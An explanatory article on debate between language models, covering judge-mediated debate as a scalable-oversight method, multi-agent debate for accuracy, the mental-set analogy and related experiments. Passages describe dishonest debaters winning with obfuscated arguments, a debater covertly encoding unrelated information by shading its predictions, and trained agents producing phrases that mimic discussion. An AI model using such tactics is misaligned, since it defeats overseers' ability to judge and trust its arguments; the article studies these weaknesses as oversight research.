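# Multi-agent debate between language models and the mental-set problem

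## How language models debate, and what a mental set is

Debate between language models is a group of techniques in which two or more AI systems that write text address the same question and respond to one another's arguments. Researchers proposed it for two purposes. The first was supervision, because a person who could not check a strong system's answer alone might still be able to judge an argument about it between two such systems. The second was accuracy, because several copies of a model might catch mistakes that a single copy misses. Each purpose led to its own procedure, but both procedures are called debate, so evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about the other.

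An agent is one instance of a language model taking part in a debate, and several agents may be copies of the same model. In multi-agent debate (MAD), agents answer a question separately, read each other's answers, revise their own over one or more rounds, and usually settle the result by vote. In judge-mediated debate, debaters argue about an answer before a human or a weaker model, who decides. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) surveyed 141 studies in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* and found no widely accepted definition of MAD. They defined it as two or more agents discussing the same task, which excludes one agent reviewing its own work. In most of the studies, every agent sees the full text of every other agent's answer, and a vote decides the result. According to the survey, the field adopted this design by convention, without systematically comparing it with the alternatives.

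### Two debaters and a judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) addressed a limit on human supervision. People can teach a system by showing it how to do a task. When they cannot do the task themselves, they can often still grade the result. For example, someone who could not steer a robot through a backflip can still see whether it has done one. Neither method works when an answer contains flaws too subtle for a person to notice. A second system could point out the flaws, but its criticism might also be flawed, and so might the reply to that criticism. Irving and colleagues proposed letting the systems continue this exchange as a game. The idea became one of the main candidates for scalable oversight, meaning methods by which people or weaker models supervise systems whose work they could not check unaided.

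Two agents see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "favour the agent that made the most useful true statement". One agent's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each to win as often as it can. The debate exists to train the agents, so once they have learned, a user can take the opening answer without running a debate.

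The case for debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, an agent that has played enough of these games should do best by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One agent recommends Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it is warmer. The first agent objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The agents follow the one line of argument that decides the answer, without going through the beaches, the weather by month or the case for Hawaii. The judge has to assess only the last step of that argument. The theoretical limits of such a game are a question for complexity theory, the mathematics of how hard problems are.

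Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a debate worth judging, so the first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Irving and colleagues then had two search programs that could see the whole picture take turns choosing the pixels. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and the honest program won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the classifier was right 48.2% of the time when they were chosen at random, and the honest program won 85.2% of the debates. A good part of the gain came from a rule that the dishonest program must name its false digit in advance. Without that rule, the honest program won only 74.4% of the six-pixel debates.

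The pixels in this game were always real, so neither side could make up evidence, but debaters who argue in words can. Irving and colleagues worried that human judges might side with whatever they already believed, or might not follow a debate about, say, a proof thousands of pages long.

### Copies that correct each other

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) used debate without a judge or any training. ChatGPT was already available by then, but it made confident mistakes and invented facts. They modelled the debate on a careful student in an exam, who solves a problem in two ways and looks harder when the results differ. Copies of one model can stand in for the two ways because a model's output is partly random, so asking the same question twice may produce different working and a different answer.

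The example below uses a problem from Du and colleagues, who print a debate on it between two agents. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. How many gems are there? There are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, so the total is 595. The third agent in the example is invented to bring the group up to the usual size.

1. The three agents answer separately. The first sets up a muddled equation, falls back on trial and error and gets 225. The second gets 595. The third doubles the diamonds instead of the rubies and gets 665. A vote at this point would be a three-way tie.
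2. Each agent receives the other two solutions in full, with a request to use them "as additional information" and answer again. The first now accepts that there are 140 rubies but takes 35 off the emeralds as well, and gets 560. The second stays at 595. The third spots its slip and moves to 595.
3. The agents exchange their revised solutions in the same way. The first drops its extra subtraction and joins the others.
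4. A program counts the final answers, and 595 wins by three to none.

That makes nine answers in all, three at the start and three in each of two rounds of revision. Some papers count the separate first answers as round one. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) does this but otherwise follows the protocol of Du and colleagues. Under that count, "two rounds" means six answers, which matters when estimating how much computation a debate takes.

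Now suppose the same question goes before a judge who cannot do the whole sum. One debater answers 595 and the other 560. The first explains that there are 140 rubies, so there are 280 emeralds. The second subtracts the 35 and gets 245 emeralds. The first points out that the puzzle applies the 35 only to the rubies. The judge checks this by rereading one clause of the puzzle and rules for 595 without doing the sum.

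The second debater never conceded, because conceding would have meant losing. Multi-agent debate instead relies on agents changing their answers in response to each other, and no outside judge decides whether they settled on the right one. A judged debate therefore fails when the judge accepts the wrong side's argument, while multi-agent debate fails when the agents persuade each other of a mistake or all start with the same wrong answer.

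### Why not ask one model to check itself?

Self-review would take less computation than either procedure. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. The model answered, reviewed its answer and reported any problems, then answered again using the review. Accuracy fell when the models had no outside help. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two reviews, and Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 41.8%.

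Earlier studies had reported gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues traced much of the improvement to a stopping rule. The experimenters had compared each answer with the correct one and ended the review as soon as the model got it right, so a review could never spoil a correct answer. Under that rule, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on the word problems. Without it, the model has to decide which answers to keep. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the word problems, and its changes more often turned a right answer wrong than a wrong one right.

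Huang and colleagues give two reasons. The models could not reliably tell whether their own reasoning was correct, and a request for review is an additional prompt that may push a model away from a first answer that was already the best it could give. This does the most harm on multiple-choice questions, where the wrong options are written to look plausible.

Self-review sometimes helped. In experiments by Du and colleagues, it raised accuracy on arithmetic from 67.0% to 72.1%, but lowered accuracy on exam questions from 63.9% to 57.7%. All these models date from 2023, so the size of the drops is no guide to how models of late 2026 would perform.

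Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, describe what looks like the opposite fault, which they call "degeneration of thought". Once a model has become confident in an answer, further reflection produces no new ideas, even when the answer is wrong. They suggest three causes: biases absorbed in training, resistance to changing a position, and the lack of any outside view. Their example is a puzzle that asks how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around the outside of another circle with three times its radius. The right answer is four, because the trip around adds one turn to the three expected from the ratio of the circumferences. A model that had answered three reviewed its work, reported no errors in its understanding, formula or calculation, and gave three again.

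The models tested by Huang and colleagues changed their answers too readily, while those tested by Liang and colleagues hardly changed them at all. Both findings could have the same cause, which is that the models can't reliably identify wrong answers. A model with this limitation will sometimes change a right answer and sometimes keep a wrong one, depending on the question and the wording of the prompt.

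Liang and colleagues addressed this by adding a second debater, which is prompted to disagree with the first, give reasons and offer its own answer. After each round, a judge decides whether a correct solution has emerged. If none has by the third round, the judge extracts a final answer from the whole exchange. In the main experiments, the judge is the same model as the debaters. The format resembles judge-mediated debate, but its aim is to produce a better answer rather than to test whether a weak judge can supervise a strong system.

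### The first results

Du and colleagues ran most of their tests on GPT-3.5, with three agents and two rounds. Among the methods they compared was a plain vote among three separate answers. This is a small-scale version of self-consistency, which samples several independent answers from a model and takes the most common one. It works when the wrong answers differ from one another, so that the right answer is the most common.

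| Accuracy (%), Du and colleagues | One answer | Self-review | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 63.9 | 57.7 | not run | 71.1 |
| Biographies of computer scientists | 66.0 | 68.3 | not run | 73.8 |
| Legal chess moves | 29.3 | 38.8 | not run | 45.2 |

Debate came first in every row. Du and colleagues used only a hundred word problems, which left the scores uncertain by nearly four points either way, so debate's four-point lead over a vote there could be noise. Its lead of almost thirteen points in arithmetic is much less likely to be. Debate also used six or nine answers, depending on how one counts rounds, while the vote used three.

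Debate can reach a correct answer when a majority vote on the agents' first answers would not. In one printed example, three agents faced a puzzle about numbers on the faces of a cube and answered 18, 1001 and 31. After reading each other's work, all three answered 31, which is correct. Du and colleagues also found debates in which every agent started with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one.

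Some groups also settled on a wrong answer and affirmed it confidently. The agents were generally agreeable, which Du and colleagues attributed to models being trained to follow instructions and please people. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers. When all the copies gave the same answer at the start, it was very hard to persuade any of them to change it. That is reassuring if the shared answer is right, but if it is wrong, no agent has a different answer to offer the others.

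Liang and colleagues tested their version on 200 trick questions, where the obvious answer is usually wrong. GPT-3.5 got 26.0% right on its own, 27.5% with self-review, 29.5% with self-consistency and 37.0% with debate. GPT-4, a stronger model, got 51.0% on its own. In translation from Chinese, GPT-3.5 translated a phrase about destroying an enemy division as eating it up. Self-review did not correct the mistake, but debate produced "eliminate".

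Trick questions suit this method. If three out of four first answers are wrong, an agent told to disagree has an advantage regardless of how good its arguments are. The judge's choices are consistent with this. In 200 debates between copies of GPT-4, it chose the dissenting side 124 times and the opening side 67 times. A moderate level of disagreement worked best, and debaters told to disagree on every point did worse than those given milder instructions.

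### Personas and reasoning methods

If debate needs disagreement, an obvious step is to make the copies less alike. The easiest way is to use the prompt to give each copy a persona, meaning a character or role. When Du and colleagues cast their agents as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician, accuracy on exam questions rose from 71.1% to 74.2%. The hundred personas written for a later paper, *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, range from a "meticulous analyst" to a "Zen master communicating in koans".

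A persona changes how a model's answer sounds, but it may not change the reasoning steps. Agents given the personas of a doctor and a mathematician can both solve the gem problem by the same steps and make the same mistake. A reasoning method is a prompting procedure that determines how the agent works through a problem. *Breaking Mental Set to Improve Reasoning through Diverse Multi-Agent Debate* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses three reasoning methods on text problems. One of its examples, finding the area of a triangle with sides 5, 12 and 13, is enough to show how the methods differ.

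- Chain-of-thought prompting has the model solve the problem step by step. It might work out the angles, find that one of them is a right angle, and take half of 5 × 12 to reach 30.
- Step-back prompting asks first for the general principle behind the problem. Here that is Pythagoras's theorem: 25 + 144 = 169, so the triangle is right-angled and the area follows.
- Program-of-thoughts prompting has the model write a short Python program that computes the answer, for instance from a formula that needs only the three side lengths.

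The three can go wrong in different ways. A multiplication error that ruins the first will not occur in the third, where the computer does the multiplying, but misreading the question would ruin all three.

### The mental set

A mental set, long studied in psychology, is the tendency to keep using a familiar way of solving problems when another would work better or is the only one that works. Researchers also use the German word *Einstellung*. A closely related effect is functional fixedness, which *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving* describes as familiarity with an object's usual use keeping people from seeing other uses. For example, people may see a box only as a container and never think of standing a candle on it.

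Abraham Luchins published the standard demonstration in 1942. People get three unmarked jars of known size and have to measure out a given amount of water. DePaul University's *The water jar problem* reproduces a series of these problems. In an early one, jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 quarts, and the target is 100. People can solve it by filling B, then pouring off enough to fill A once and C twice, which is B − A − 2C, or 127 − 21 − 6. The same formula solves the next four problems. In a later problem, the jars hold 23, 49 and 3 quarts and the target is 20. The formula still works, since 49 − 23 − 6 is 20, but so does the simpler 23 − 3, which people who have just practised the formula tend to miss. When the jars hold 28, 76 and 3 quarts and the target is 25, the formula fails because it gives 42, and only A − C works.

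Luchins thought that one practice problem was enough to create a mental set and that more made no difference. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, tested this by giving 81 students between zero and forty practice problems. The students then solved two problems that allowed either the practised method or a shorter one. Of the students without practice, 76% used the shorter method on both problems, compared with 22% of those who had one practice problem and none of those who had ten.

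Every student who had done ten practice problems still solved the problem that requires the short method, but only 75% of those who had done twenty and 43% of those who had done forty did. The six groups had only 81 students in total, so the exact percentages are rough. The mental set made students do unnecessary work almost at once, but it kept them from reaching correct answers only after long practice. A benchmark that scores final answers, as nearly all tests of debate do, would detect the missed answers but not the extra work.

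*Unconditional Perseveration of the Short-Term Mental Set in Chunk Decomposition* distinguishes short-term mental sets, which form when someone repeats one solution over a short time, from long-term sets, which come with expertise in a field. A debating agent usually hasn't worked through a series of similar problems just before the debate, so the long-term kind is the closer comparison.

Liu and colleagues applied the idea of a mental set to language models. They argued that training leaves a model with habitual ways of thinking, which its copies share, so copies that debate each other can repeat the same wrong approach round after round. Whether models really have mental sets has to be tested by measurement, but the analogy led to a proposed remedy, Diverse Multi-Agent Debate (DMAD), in which the agents are all the same model but each must use a different reasoning method.

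## What the mathematics says about debate

Giving each agent a different reasoning method can help only if debate makes good use of the differences. Theorists have studied this for both forms of debate. They use complexity theory to work out how hard a problem a weak judge can settle when two strong debaters argue, and probability theory to work out whether agents in a debate that ends in a vote become more accurate by reading each other's answers.

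### A weak judge and an enormous argument

Irving and colleagues modelled the judge as a computer program that must finish in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, such a program can solve the problems in the class P. If one strong system gives it a solution to check, it can settle any problem in the larger class NP. Solving a giant sudoku is an example, because a finished grid is easy to check even when it was very hard to find.

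Debate adds an opponent. In a debate of two statements, Alice should win if she can say something to which Bob has no good reply. In a debate of three, she should win if she can say something that leaves her a good answer to any reply Bob makes. Each further statement adds another reply to account for. Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, and both sides play perfectly, a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. The proof is short because complexity theorists already knew how to rewrite every such problem as a chain of moves and replies.

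Counting prime numbers shows how a short exchange can replace a huge computation. There are 25 primes below 100. Suppose Alice says there are 26. She then has to say how many lie below 50 and how many above. The true numbers are 15 and 10, so at least one of hers must be too high. Bob points to that half, Alice splits it again, and after about seven splits they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge tests that number. Counting the primes below a trillion would take about forty splits, and the judge would only have to check that Alice's counts add up and test one number.

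The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never gets the last, simple question wrong. Bob, for example, must be able to count the primes himself to know which half of the range Alice has miscounted. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE. It led them to hope that the debaters' abilities, not the judge's, would limit what debate could solve.

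They also found questions that resist this kind of splitting. Suppose Alice simulates a process with many random steps and reports the outcome. She can choose the random events to suit herself, so that each step looks plausible but the whole run is extremely unlikely. Bob then cannot point to any single bad step.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The assumption of unlimited computing power mattered when people tried the game. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people argued about physics questions and other people judged. Dishonest debaters at first got away with evasive and ambiguous statements, and rule changes dealt with much of this. One rule, designed for AI debaters, lets Bob question a saved copy of Alice that does not know how the debate continued, which makes it hard for her to change the meaning of an earlier statement.

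Barnes and Christiano found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false conclusion in which a few steps are wrong but neither debater knows which. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The honest debater relies on a quick test that proves a number has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors and splits this claim in two, saying that there is no factor below some number X and none above it. At least one part is false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number. The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

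This trick would probably fail, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing whether any exist. Barnes and Christiano found the physics arguments harder to tell apart. A debater could build one by repeatedly choosing a sub-claim that was probably true if the answer was right and had about an even chance of being true if it was wrong. After enough of these choices, the debater would be assuming several false sub-claims without knowing which ones were false, and could derive the wrong answer from them. Honest arguments were also long and needed almost every step to hold. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to side with the honest debater.

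Barnes and Christiano concluded that, when debaters have limited power, a judge can trust an argument in two cases. Either the argument is small enough to search for a flaw, or it is robust enough that only many flaws together could overturn it. They thought that neither kind of argument would be available for many important decisions.

### Rules for debaters with limited power

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded in 2024 with doubly-efficient debate, which limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates it with a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The review's instructions call for many human judgements, such as whether a study has a clear flaw in its methods. The debate then has three steps.

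1. Alice carries out the instructions and writes down every step. Wherever they call for a judgement, she predicts what a person would say.
2. Bob points to one step that he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, which takes at most one human judgement. Alice wins if the step is correct, and Bob wins if it is not.

Bob can find a mistake because each step is simple enough to check by itself. The honest side needs only slightly more computation than the task requires, even against an opponent that uses far more.

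People do not always give the same judgement twice, so in the full version Alice predicts the probability of each judgement. To settle a dispute, the judge collects many judgements and compares their average with Alice's prediction. The number needed does not grow with the length of the task. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives a version of the rules with a formula for this number. If an error in the judgements can shift the probability of the final answer by no more than the size of the error, the formula gives more than 19 million judgements for one dispute. Mathematicians often use larger constants than necessary to simplify a proof, so a practical version might need far fewer.

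More fundamentally, Alice has to write out the whole task in steps that a person can judge. A model may reach its answer through learned shortcuts, and spelling these out could take an impossible number of steps. If Alice instead writes a short version and expands only the step that Bob disputes, the obfuscated argument returns, because the short version can contain one false entry that neither debater can identify.

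Prover-estimator debate, which the same three researchers introduced in 2025, limits the arguments that Alice may use. She splits a claim into parts and Bob estimates how likely each part is to be true, so he never has to name the false one. The method works for claims that Alice can split in a stable way, meaning that small errors about the parts do not change the conclusion. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses: the method ensures honest answers on average but not on every question, and Bob's winning strategy may depend in a complicated way on how Alice lies.

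Li and colleagues designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Their example is a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on the subject are sound and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice lists 66 as sound and supporting the claim. If the claim is false, the real number is at most 49, so at least 17 of her entries are false. If Bob checks one at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of finding a false one. If Alice had listed only 50 papers, a single false entry could overturn the claim, and Bob's chance of finding it might be only one in fifty. The rules therefore make Alice lose at once if Bob shows that her argument is this fragile.

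Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, measures how fragile an argument is. To calculate it, Bob gives each part of the argument a weight, so that any set of errors that would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total of all the weights is ρ. With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. With 50 supporting papers, ρ is 50. For an argument in which every one of n steps must hold, ρ is n. Bob then picks a part at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one.

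The debate continues inside the part Bob picked, and after d levels his chance of exposing a lie is at least 1/ρ^d. With 99 parts at each of three levels and a ρ of 4, that chance is at least one in 64, so about 190 repetitions would be enough to expose a lie with 95% probability. Checking every part at the bottom level would take 970,299 judgements. The rules make honesty the best strategy for both sides on every question, whatever the opponent does.

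The rules restrict honest debaters whose best argument is fragile. A long mathematical proof fails if one step fails, so under these rules Alice would need a sturdier way to make the case. Li and colleagues proved that any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box, which it can question but not look inside, needs a number of judgements that grows at least as fast as ρ^d. For arguments that debaters build by repeated splitting, this result is a precise form of what Barnes and Christiano had suspected.

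### Hidden aims and unknown judges

All these rules aim at a correct verdict. Holland and colleagues point out that a debater may have many honest ways to win and can choose among them for another purpose. In their analysis of doubly-efficient debate, the judge overlooks very small errors in Alice's predicted probabilities, so Alice can shift each prediction slightly up or down to signal a fact unrelated to the question. Each shifted prediction reveals very little, but the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and if the shifts are small enough they don't affect who wins.

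An extra check across groups of rounds limits persistent shading but gives the judge more work. Holland and colleagues measured the information present in the transcript, whether or not a judge would notice it, so their result does not show that anyone would be misled. In an ordinary debate, the same freedom would let a debater win with accurate facts chosen and ordered to leave a slanted impression.

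The proofs also assume that the debaters know how the judge decides. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that debate is a training method, so the debaters have to learn this from verdicts. In their model, one debater proposes an answer to each new question, the two exchange arguments, and they see the judge's verdict but not whether it was right. Lechner and colleagues constructed problems that debaters cannot learn to solve when they oppose each other. Debaters who cooperate to get as much information as possible from the judge can learn the same problems after a fixed number of mistakes.

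Wrong verdicts also do more damage than wrong labels do in ordinary machine learning. For any number d above 1, Lechner and colleagues found problems on which a learner with a perfect judge needs to make only d mistakes. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to d times k. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels lead to about k mistakes plus a term that matters less and less as k grows. These problems are constructed worst cases, so training on real questions might go much better. But the PSPACE theorem doesn't show whether training can find a winning strategy, and the strategy is of no use if it can't. Experiments are needed to measure how often real judges give wrong verdicts.

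### A model of debate that ends in a vote

Multi-agent debate has no judge to mislead, and its theory is much simpler. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) models an agent as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The agent chooses each answer with probability proportional to its weight. It then sees every agent's answer, including its own, and adds one to an answer's weight for each agent that gave it.

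Suppose three agents each hold a weight of 2 for the right answer and 3 for a wrong one, so each is right with probability 2/5. After they have seen all three answers, each agent has a total weight of 8. The share for the right answer depends on how many of the three answers were right.

| Agents that were right | Probability | New share for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 2/8 = 0.25 |
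| One | 43.2% | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| Two | 28.8% | 4/8 = 0.5 |
| Three | 6.4% | 5/8 = 0.625 |

On average, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 agents are right, so the expected share is (2 + 1.2)/8 = 0.4, the same as before. A particular debate may move the agents towards or away from the right answer, but the gains and losses cancel out on average. The same is true in every later round. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale.

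Choi and colleagues proved the result for any starting weights, provided that each agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical agents that all read each other meet this condition. Agents arranged in a line or a ring, each reading only its neighbours, may not. The most important assumption is that agents count answers and ignore reasons, so a proof has no more influence than a guess. In the cube puzzle of Du and colleagues, one agent had the right answer and the other two adopted it. That might have been persuasion, but under the model's assumptions it could only be chance.

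The theorem is about one agent's chance of being right, but a debate ends in a vote. In the example, a vote on the first answers is right 35.2% of the time, and a vote after one round of debate is right 35.8% of the time. With the weights swapped, so that each agent starts out right 60% of the time, debate lowers the vote's accuracy from 64.8% to 64.2%. A vote amplifies the agents' lean, and debate slightly weakens this effect because reading the same answers makes the agents more alike. So even in the model, debate can do slightly better than a vote on the first answers when the agents lean towards the wrong answer.

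If agents are more likely to give the right answer than any other, even at well under 50%, a vote among enough of them will almost certainly pick it. Choi and colleagues proved this for more than K/Δ² agents, where K is the number of possible answers and Δ is the right answer's lead over the next most likely answer. If the right answer has a 40% chance and two wrong answers have 30% each, the proof requires more than 300 agents, but the debates in their experiments had at most five. If a wrong answer is the most likely, adding voters makes the result worse.

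### How well the model fits

To test their account, Choi and colleagues ran debates between five copies of a model on seven benchmarks. They used two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. The table compares a vote on the five first answers with a vote after two rounds of revision, in which every agent read all the other agents' answers.

| Accuracy (%) | One answer | Vote | Debate |
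|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, average of seven benchmarks | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 |
| Qwen, average of seven benchmarks | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 |
| Qwen, arithmetic | 81.4 | 99.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen, word problems (GSM8K) | 87.1 | 94.0 | 88.7 |
| Qwen, formal logic | 49.1 | 54.0 | 55.6 |
| Qwen, common-sense questions | 81.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 |

The vote did better on average, although it used five answers per question and the debate used fifteen. Debate led on formal logic by only two questions out of 126. With GPT-4 and with a larger Qwen model, the two methods scored nearly the same. When the agents had personas, debate scored higher than the vote on medical questions (84.2% to 82.4%) but lower on word problems (80.3% to 93.7%).

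Du and colleagues had found that debate beat the vote on the same kind of word problems. The results may differ partly because of how the experimenters extracted the final answer from each agent's text. When Choi and colleagues used Du and colleagues' extraction method, debate also beat the vote, by 75.3% to 67.0%. When they had every agent put its final answer in a fixed format, the vote beat debate by 94.0% to 88.7%. Some of debate's apparent advantage may therefore have come from answers that were easier for a program to read.

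Choi and colleagues also tested the martingale directly by following the average accuracy of the five agents from round to round. For Qwen, it stayed at about 80% over five rounds on medical questions but fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. The arithmetic series starts at 54.0%, although single agents answering alone got 81.4%, so it apparently begins after the first exchange of answers. If so, accuracy fell by 27 percentage points during that exchange, where the model predicts no change. The model may correctly predict that debate seldom adds much, but it doesn't account for how much real agents can lower each other's accuracy.

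In another test, Choi and colleagues made any agent that reached the right answer keep it for the rest of the debate. Qwen's accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50.0% to 68.3%. Nobody could use this rule in practice, because it requires knowing the answers. They also tried two practical rules that draw agents towards the previous round's majority. These raised Qwen's average over the seven benchmarks to about 76%, slightly below the 76.9% of a plain vote.

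### What different mistakes are worth

Debate can help most on questions where at least one agent is right but the majority is not. The number of such questions depends on whether the agents make the same mistakes.

| | Independent mistakes | Identical answers |
|---|---|---|
| At least one agent is right | 93.6% | 60% |
| The majority is right | 64.8% | 60% |

If the agents' mistakes are independent, all three are wrong in 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of cases. The 28.8-point gap between the two rows comes from cases where exactly one agent is right, so debate can close it only if that agent persuades the other two. If the agents always give the same answer, there is no gap, and debate can help only if one of them comes up with a new answer.

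Copies of a model tend to find the same questions hard, so they can share mistakes even when their answers vary by chance. Suppose each of three copies is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, for an overall accuracy of 60%. A majority vote gets 59.4%, slightly less than a single copy, and at least one copy is right in 82.8% of cases. Only measurement can show how much the mistakes of real models overlap. Giving the agents different reasoning methods is meant to make their mistakes more independent. Even if it does, the agents still have to recognise the right answer when only one of them has it.

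### Varied starting answers and stated confidence

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, used the model of Choi and colleagues to design a remedy for each part of this problem. To get more varied starting answers, they drew ten answers and chose five that included as many different ones as possible. They proved that this makes success more likely, but the proof assumes the main point, that debates with more distinct starting answers succeed at least as often. This assumption may not hold. For example, if six of the ten answers are right and the other four are wrong in four different ways, the procedure keeps one right answer and all four wrong ones, which turns a clear majority into a five-way tie.

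The selection raised the chance that at least one agent started with the right answer from 79.2% to 91.0% for Qwen and from 74.2% to 90.3% for Llama. Final accuracy improved much less. Debates with varied starting answers beat a plain vote in 11 of 16 comparisons, but with both models they did worse than the vote on the full MMLU collection of exam questions. Evidently, the agents often failed to settle on the right answer even when one of them had started with it.

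In debates without the selection, the variety of starting answers was only weakly related to how much the debate helped. Over 26,624 cases, the correlation was 0.070 for Qwen and 0.019 for Llama, so variety accounted for at most half a percent of the variation in how much debate helped. Zhu and colleagues also tried to get more variety by raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, but five Qwen answers included an average of 1.45 different ones at the usual temperature and 1.42 at the higher one. Some of the extra randomness only changed the language of the answer to Chinese or Korean.

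The other remedy is meant to help agents recognise a right answer. Each agent states its confidence from 0 to 10, and more confident answers count for more. In the earlier example with weights of 2 and 3, suppose each right answer adds 0.9 to an agent's weights and each wrong answer adds 0.5. The expected share for the right answer rises from 0.4 to 0.437 in one round.

Zhu and colleagues present a theorem that the right answer's expected share rises whenever right answers carry more confidence on average than wrong ones. The theorem is false as stated, and its proof treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages, which is not valid in general. Suppose three agents start with weights of 0.5 for each of two answers. A right answer adds either 1 or 0.01, with equal probability, and a wrong answer always adds 0.5. Right answers carry slightly more confidence on average, yet the right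 answer's expected share falls from 0.5 to 0.474. The conclusion does hold under the stricter condition that right answers are at least as likely as wrong ones to exceed any given level of confidence, and more likely to exceed some levels.

Language models are often confident when they are wrong, so Zhu and colleagues trained theirs in two stages. They first rewarded the models for stating high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones. Then they rewarded each model for reaching the right answer after reading the others' answers and confidence. During this training, the models stopped discussing each other's reasoning and gave only a final answer. The researchers countered this by rewarding words and phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical", which may encourage the appearance of discussion more than actual discussion.

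The table compares a vote with three kinds of debate that all begin from varied answers. In the first, the agents get no training. In the second, they are trained to choose the best answer but state no confidence. The third is the full method. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions that Zhu and colleagues kept out of the training.

| Accuracy (%) | Vote | Debate, no training | Debate, trained to choose | Debate, trained with confidence |
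|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, word problems (GSM8K) | 90.8 | 92.0 | 89.3 | 93.2 |
| Qwen, exam questions (MMLU) | 76.4 | 74.3 | 75.2 | 76.9 |
| Qwen, science questions (GPQA) | 33.5 | 33.4 | 35.3 | 36.1 |
| Llama, word problems (GSM8K) | 87.0 | 86.3 | 89.1 | 89.0 |
| Llama, exam questions (MMLU) | 71.1 | 68.7 | 70.0 | 71.3 |
| Llama, science questions (GPQA) | 29.0 | 32.1 | 35.0 | 35.2 |

The full method beat the vote in all 16 comparisons, though by half a point or less on MMLU. Confidence contributed almost nothing to Llama's six-point gain on the science questions, since the agents trained only to choose did nearly as well. The full method also used thirty answers per question, compared with five for the vote, in addition to the compute needed for training. Zhu and colleagues did not test a vote among the trained agents' first answers, weighted by stated confidence, so it is unclear how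 much of the improvement required debate.

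## Measurements of fixed thinking and shared mistakes

The comparison with human mental sets raises the questions of whether a model keeps to one approach when another would work and how often agents make the same mistakes. The evidence on shared mistakes is much stronger, but it does not settle whether models have mental sets, because copies of a model can also fail together when they all lack the same fact. A mental set also need not cause mistakes, so a test for one has to look at how a solver reaches an answer, as the water-jar studies did.

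### Sums meant to induce a set

Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, tried to reproduce this design with twelve sums from a psychology experiment. Six have a shortcut. In 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, the sevens cancel, leaving 5 + 9. The other six, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, require the whole calculation. A model that forms a mental set should do the whole calculation even on the shortcut sums after working on the others. The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o, and recorded correct answers and the number of steps.

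The order of the sums had no effect on the number of steps. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models averaged three steps in every condition. Without that request, their correct answers took one step. Accuracy mostly rose when the other kind of sum came first. For example, with step-by-step reasoning, Llama-3.1-70B got four shortcut sums right instead of three.

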